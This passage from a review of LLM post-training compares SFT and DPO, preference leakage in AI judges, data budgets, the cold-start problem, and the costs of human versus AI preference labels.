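| SFT on the evaluator's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the evaluator's preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text, so it does not show that SFT is inherently more prone to leakage. SFT on answers that GPT-4o had selected but not written might well show much less leakage. The comparison does strengthen the doubts about Sharma and colleagues' result, since GPT-4 graded student models trained to imitate it. At win rates near 50%, a leakage score of 23.6% amounts to about 12 percentage points, enough to change the order of two closely matched methods.

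The effect depends on the models involved. SFT students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when those two models were the evaluators. Choosing another evaluator from the same family reduced leakage but did not always remove it. Average leakage was 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as evaluators, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The evaluators did little better than guessing when asked to identify their own students. Much of the bias came from style and formatting. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. Leakage was also smaller on mathematical questions, which have definite answers and so depend less on the evaluator's preferences.

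Li and colleagues then tested ways to correct GPT-4's bias, using answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student than an unrelated model. Neither warning GPT-4 about the bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

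## How much data each method needs and what it costs

More labels from the same judge cannot remove its biases, and even with a good judge, extra labels eventually stop improving the model. The number of labels this takes depends on how much the model has already learned about the task, and their price depends on the judge. Recent figures for a single AI preference label range from a tenth of a cent to two cents.

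### Dividing a fixed number of examples

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned models more than 1,000 times to find how developers should divide a budget between SFT answers and preference pairs. They tried budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, counting each answer or pair as one example, and gave SFT all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget. For example, with 10,000 examples and a quarter for SFT, they trained a model with SFT on 2,500 answers and then with DPO on 7,500 pairs. The main models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have had only general training.

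| Task | SFT answers | Source of preference labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Written by people | People | GPT-4o compares with a human-written summary |
| Helpfulness | Rated highest by people | People | GPT-4o compares with a reference answer |
| Following instructions | Made by AI for Tülu 3 | AI | Share of instructions obeyed |
| School-level maths | Written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Share of correct answers |

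Only the last two tasks used preference labels from an AI model, so the summarisation results say nothing directly about AI judges.

SFT alone gave the best results below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, models did better when more of the examples were preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO. On maths, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

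In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), DPO on 65 or 97 pairs after SFT on sonnets raised a text-similarity score of about 42 by less than 0.3. Using 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts added nothing, which suggests that new prompts help more than extra rejected answers to old ones. Raghavendra and colleagues noticed worse results in early trials when they used the same prompts for SFT and DPO, so they kept the two sets separate.

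### The cold-start problem

DPO without SFT did poorly. The 1B and 3B Llama models learned little or nothing from it on any task. Given enough pairs, the 8B model improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Using under 10% of the budget for SFT first largely solved it, and improved maths results by 15% to 20%.

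One of their test problems shows what each stage contributes. Two pairs of heels, one costing $33 and the other twice as much, together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. The task is to find the price of the boots, which is $104.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | Several numbered steps, then the same wrong line over and over |
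| SFT on 1,000 answers | $94, neatly set out, but with the $5 subtracted instead of added |
| SFT on 1,000 answers, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | $104, neatly set out |

The averages over 50 test problems fit this example. The model trained only with DPO wrote answers averaging 568 characters, compared with 446 for the model trained with both stages and 457 for the training answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model. The untrained model often answers in a word or two, even when instructed to write numbered steps, and DPO penalises moving far from that behaviour. Lowering beta, which weakens the penalty, slightly improved the maths scores. After a little SFT, the reference model already writes in steps, so DPO no longer has to move the model far from it.

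The way they built the pairs may also have contributed. A Llama model already trained with SFT on 1,000 maths answers wrote both answers in every pair, so in many pairs both probably followed the required format. A model learns little about the format from such pairs, just as it may have learned little about where to stop from Erfanian and colleagues' code pairs.

### Models that already know the format

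The threshold of 1,000 examples applies to models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. VERI-DPO cut errors sharply with only 1,513 pairs, but it started from a model that Meta had already trained to do so.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports a case where DPO led from the start. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, had also been instruction-trained. The labels came from checking answers to maths problems, without a judge. Rejection fine-tuning is SFT on a model's own answers that pass such a check.

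| Training | 100 examples | 500 | 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |

The decline in the middle row more likely came from the model imitating its own answers than from memorisation, the cause Xu and colleagues give. They attribute the memorisation to a method that never trains the model against wrong answers, but ordinary SFT doesn't either, and it kept improving. Training a model on its own answers also achieved little in VERI-DPO. For held-out problems, Xu and colleagues' paper defines accuracy as giving a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which is very close to what DPO trains a model to do. If the table uses that measure, it overstates DPO's lead in solving problems.

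In *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026), which trains models to work from text compressed into images, DPO overtook SFT with more data. SFT scored 45.4 and DPO 43.3 with 10,000 examples, but with 100,000, DPO scored 53.8 and SFT 48.4. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a small model learned to use software tools from expert demonstrations. Adding a DPO stage that trained the model to prefer the expert's steps to its own matched the results of SFT alone with a quarter of the demonstrations. Sampling two to four rejected steps for each expert step helped, but sampling more added little.

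These results don't show how many pairs are enough in general. In FeedSum, the gains had almost stopped by 46,000 pairs, and Devanathan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding data.

### Human and AI labels for the same money

Human labels cost far more than AI labels, and counting examples ignores this difference. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at equal cost. It prices a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its workers. For the AI data, an 8B model from the Tülu 3 project wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it, and Qwen-3-32B chose the better summary. These pairs cost $0.0194 each. Pairs of chatbot answers, made in much the same way, cost $0.0102 each.

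A budget of $100 bought 76 human-labelled pairs of summaries or about 5,150 AI-labelled pairs. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion weights at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also at $13,000 for the human data. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the same pairs. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the models' answers with reference answers.

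The AI-labelled data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which win rates levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook the AI data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, it never overtook the AI data. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate peaked at 72% with AI data and was 59% with $13,000 of human data. Spending $13,000 on a mixture of the two gave win rates of 52% to 56%.

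A little human data made Qwen-2.5-7B worse at summarising, and it took thousands of pairs to recover:

| Human-labelled pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages an ability the model already has, and that building a better one takes more data. The other two models could hardly summarise to begin with, so they had little ability to damage.

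The exact price of human labour matters little, because even the $0.67 per preference that Lee and colleagues paid, about half the price above, is 35 times the price of an AI-labelled pair of summaries. It matters more that the two datasets differ in their summaries as well as their labels. The human preferences compare summaries collected for the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, whereas a modern chat model wrote the AI-labelled ones. Every model in the comparison was trained to imitate the chosen summaries before DPO, so some of the AI-labelled data's advantage may come from better text to imitate, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

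The evaluation of summaries is also unreliable. Two of the researchers compared the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60% of them, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On helpfulness they agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. The AI evaluator agreed with one researcher on 78% of the summary pairs and with the other on 66%, so it agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. Random disagreement tends to shrink the gap between two models, so it is unlikely to have produced a 13-point lead, but a consistent preference could have. The evaluator was instructed to reject summaries that were too long or contained stray text, and models trained on human data wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on AI data.

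### What the decline looks like

When win rates fell, models more often stopped in the middle of a sentence. Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the share rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as the win rate declined. Counting these unfinished answers is a cheap way to spot a possible drop in win rate, because it needs no judge. It doesn't work for models trained on the human-labelled Reddit summaries, because those summaries often lack a final full stop.

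Banerjee and colleagues' experiment cannot show which stage levels off, because a bigger budget meant more SFT targets as well as more pairs. Either stage could have stopped helping or started to do harm. Using the same prompts in both stages could also explain the result. Raghavendra and colleagues had avoided this after it hurt their early results. Keeping SFT at 1,000 answers and varying only the number of pairs would separate these explanations.

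At $1,000, the models trained on about 98,000 pairs of chatbot answers or 51,500 pairs of summaries. The same 8B model wrote every pair and the same judge labelled them, so later pairs probably added little new information. Models trained on human data improved more slowly but were still improving at $13,000, at least when the data came from a good source. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes ended up worse than untrained ones.

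### What one label costs

Raghavendra and colleagues paid about half as much for a preference label as for an SFT answer. Judging accounted for $2,112 of the $2,124 total cost of Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation data. The table shows both sets of costs per item.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes one maths solution for SFT | $0.0023 |
| GPT-4o supplies one preference label in maths | $0.0011 |
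| 8B model writes one post and two summaries | $0.0001 |
| 32B judge votes once on two summaries | $0.0006 |
| 32B judge votes 32 times on two summaries | $0.0191 |

(The third figure includes the cost of posts that Banerjee and colleagues generated and then threw away.)

Judging the summaries cost 167 times as much as writing them, for two main reasons. The judge model compared each pair 32 times, with the order of the summaries randomised, and the majority result became the label. It was also a larger model, which cost about six times as much per input token and seven times as much per output token. At equal token prices, judging a pair once would have cost about a fifth less than writing the post and both summaries.

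GPT-4o produced both the full solutions and the verdicts in the maths data, so the price per token was the same and the verdicts were cheaper because they were shorter. The $0.0011 covers only the verdict. A small Llama model wrote the candidate answers, which would add very little at the prices above. Raghavendra and colleagues base their costs on a single price of $2.50 per million tokens. According to *CAT* (2025), that was GPT-4o's price for input, while output cost $10. If they applied the lower price to all tokens, they underestimated both costs, and probably the cost of SFT answers by more.

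Judging therefore costs more than generating in some cases, but not in general. It costs more when a small model writes and a large one judges, and repeated votes multiply the difference. It also costs more when the judge reasons at length. Qwen-3-32B used about 676 output tokens per vote, which made up two-thirds of the judging cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), output accounted for 79% to 88% of the cost of judging with a DeepSeek model.

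Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each pair of summaries, and on average 88% of them agreed with the majority. A single vote would therefore have given the same label about 88% of the time and cut the price of a pair from $0.0194 to $0.0007. If the other 12% behaved like random flips, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula suggests that training would need about 1.7 times as many pairs, but the same money would buy 27 times as many. Extra votes therefore look wasteful on a small budget, though they make more sense once additional pairs stop helping. They can remove inconsistency but not bias. Banerjee and colleagues also lost information about how divided the votes were, because they recorded a 17–15 split and a unanimous verdict as the same label.

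The choice of judge can affect cost even more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example that uses 10,000 tokens costs at most $0.0025 with a model on the developer's own hardware and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what its crowdworkers cost. For short online comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label and $0.08 per human label.

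At these prices, labels cost the same for DPO and for SFT on judge-selected answers, because both need a judge to compare the candidates. SFT then discards the rejected answers. Labels for SFT are cheaper only when it trains on a teacher's answers without using a judge.

DPO costs more to train than SFT. Each pair contains two answers, and the reference model must also assign a probability to each. If calculating that probability takes a third as much computation as a full training step on the answer, DPO needs about 2.7 times as much computation per pair as SFT needs per answer. Developers often ignore the difference because training is much cheaper than human labels. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example. (They give $0.00001, which doesn't match those figures.) At that rate, DPO training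 would cost about $0.0005 per pair, nearly as much as a pair of summaries with a single vote, so training costs are no longer negligible when labels are this cheap.

### Choosing examples instead of adding them

If extra data soon stops helping, it may be better to spend the money on selection. For SFT, the clearest evidence comes from *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which trained a large model on 1,181 records of its own work on long tasks. The model averaged 0.421 on five tests after training on records that had passed a quality filter. After training on the same number of unfiltered records, it averaged 0.205, lower than before training. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) had models write code for 3D scenes and filtered the training examples against written criteria. SFT on the filtered examples raised a 27-billion-weight model's score from 53.0 to 70.1, compared with 63.9 for a random selection.

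Strict selection leaves fewer examples, which eventually becomes a problem too. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked answers by quality and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on larger and larger subsets. Performance rose, then fell as the subsets took in weaker answers, then recovered once there were enough examples. A small classifier selected answers about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3, so good selection need not take much compute.

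In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a smaller DPO dataset, UltraMix, from five public ones. They used Llama-3.3-70B to rate the prompts and a separate reward model to check which answer in each pair was better. In four of the five datasets, the reward model's choices matched only 70% to 80% of the labels, though some of the mismatches will be the reward model's own mistakes. UltraMix keeps 190,000 pairs with good prompts, highly rated chosen answers and labels that match the reward model's choices, plus extra pairs for neglected kinds of task. The table gives averages over 14 tests.

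| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| All Tülu 3 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 pairs whose labels the reward model accepts | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five datasets, filtered by label only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, filtered by prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set, but all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained performed better with it. They conclude that no single filter is enough. That holds for the mixture of five datasets, but on the Tülu 3 pairs alone, removing doubtful labels improved results by about one point. Filtering the mixture only by label may have left it with too much code, since one of the five datasets is large and contains only code.

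UltraMix's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Its first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat the Tülu 3 set by only 0.2 points on Llama. Djuhera and colleagues then added pairs for the skills where it was weak and measured the result on the same tests. They also used those tests for the other six models, so the results for those models show that the selection works for different models but not that it works for different tasks.

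Selecting pairs by the size of their reward gap worked less well. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps lowered Llama's average by 1.1 points, while removing pairs with doubtful labels raised it by 0.7. Geng and colleagues found that wider gaps helped only up to a point. Keeping only the widest gaps also changes which prompts remain.

UltraMix lowers the cost of training by cutting the time for Llama-3.1-8B from 11 hours to 8, but it saves nothing on labels because its filters run on pairs that are already labelled. To spend less on judging, a developer has to choose which answers to compare before sending them to the judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this by selecting two promising answers to each prompt and sending only those. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues that developers using human labels should generate many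 answers, because answers are cheap, and pay for comparisons between only the most informative pairs. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, the argument applies to AI judges too, since one 32-vote label costs as much as generating about 170 more pairs of summaries.
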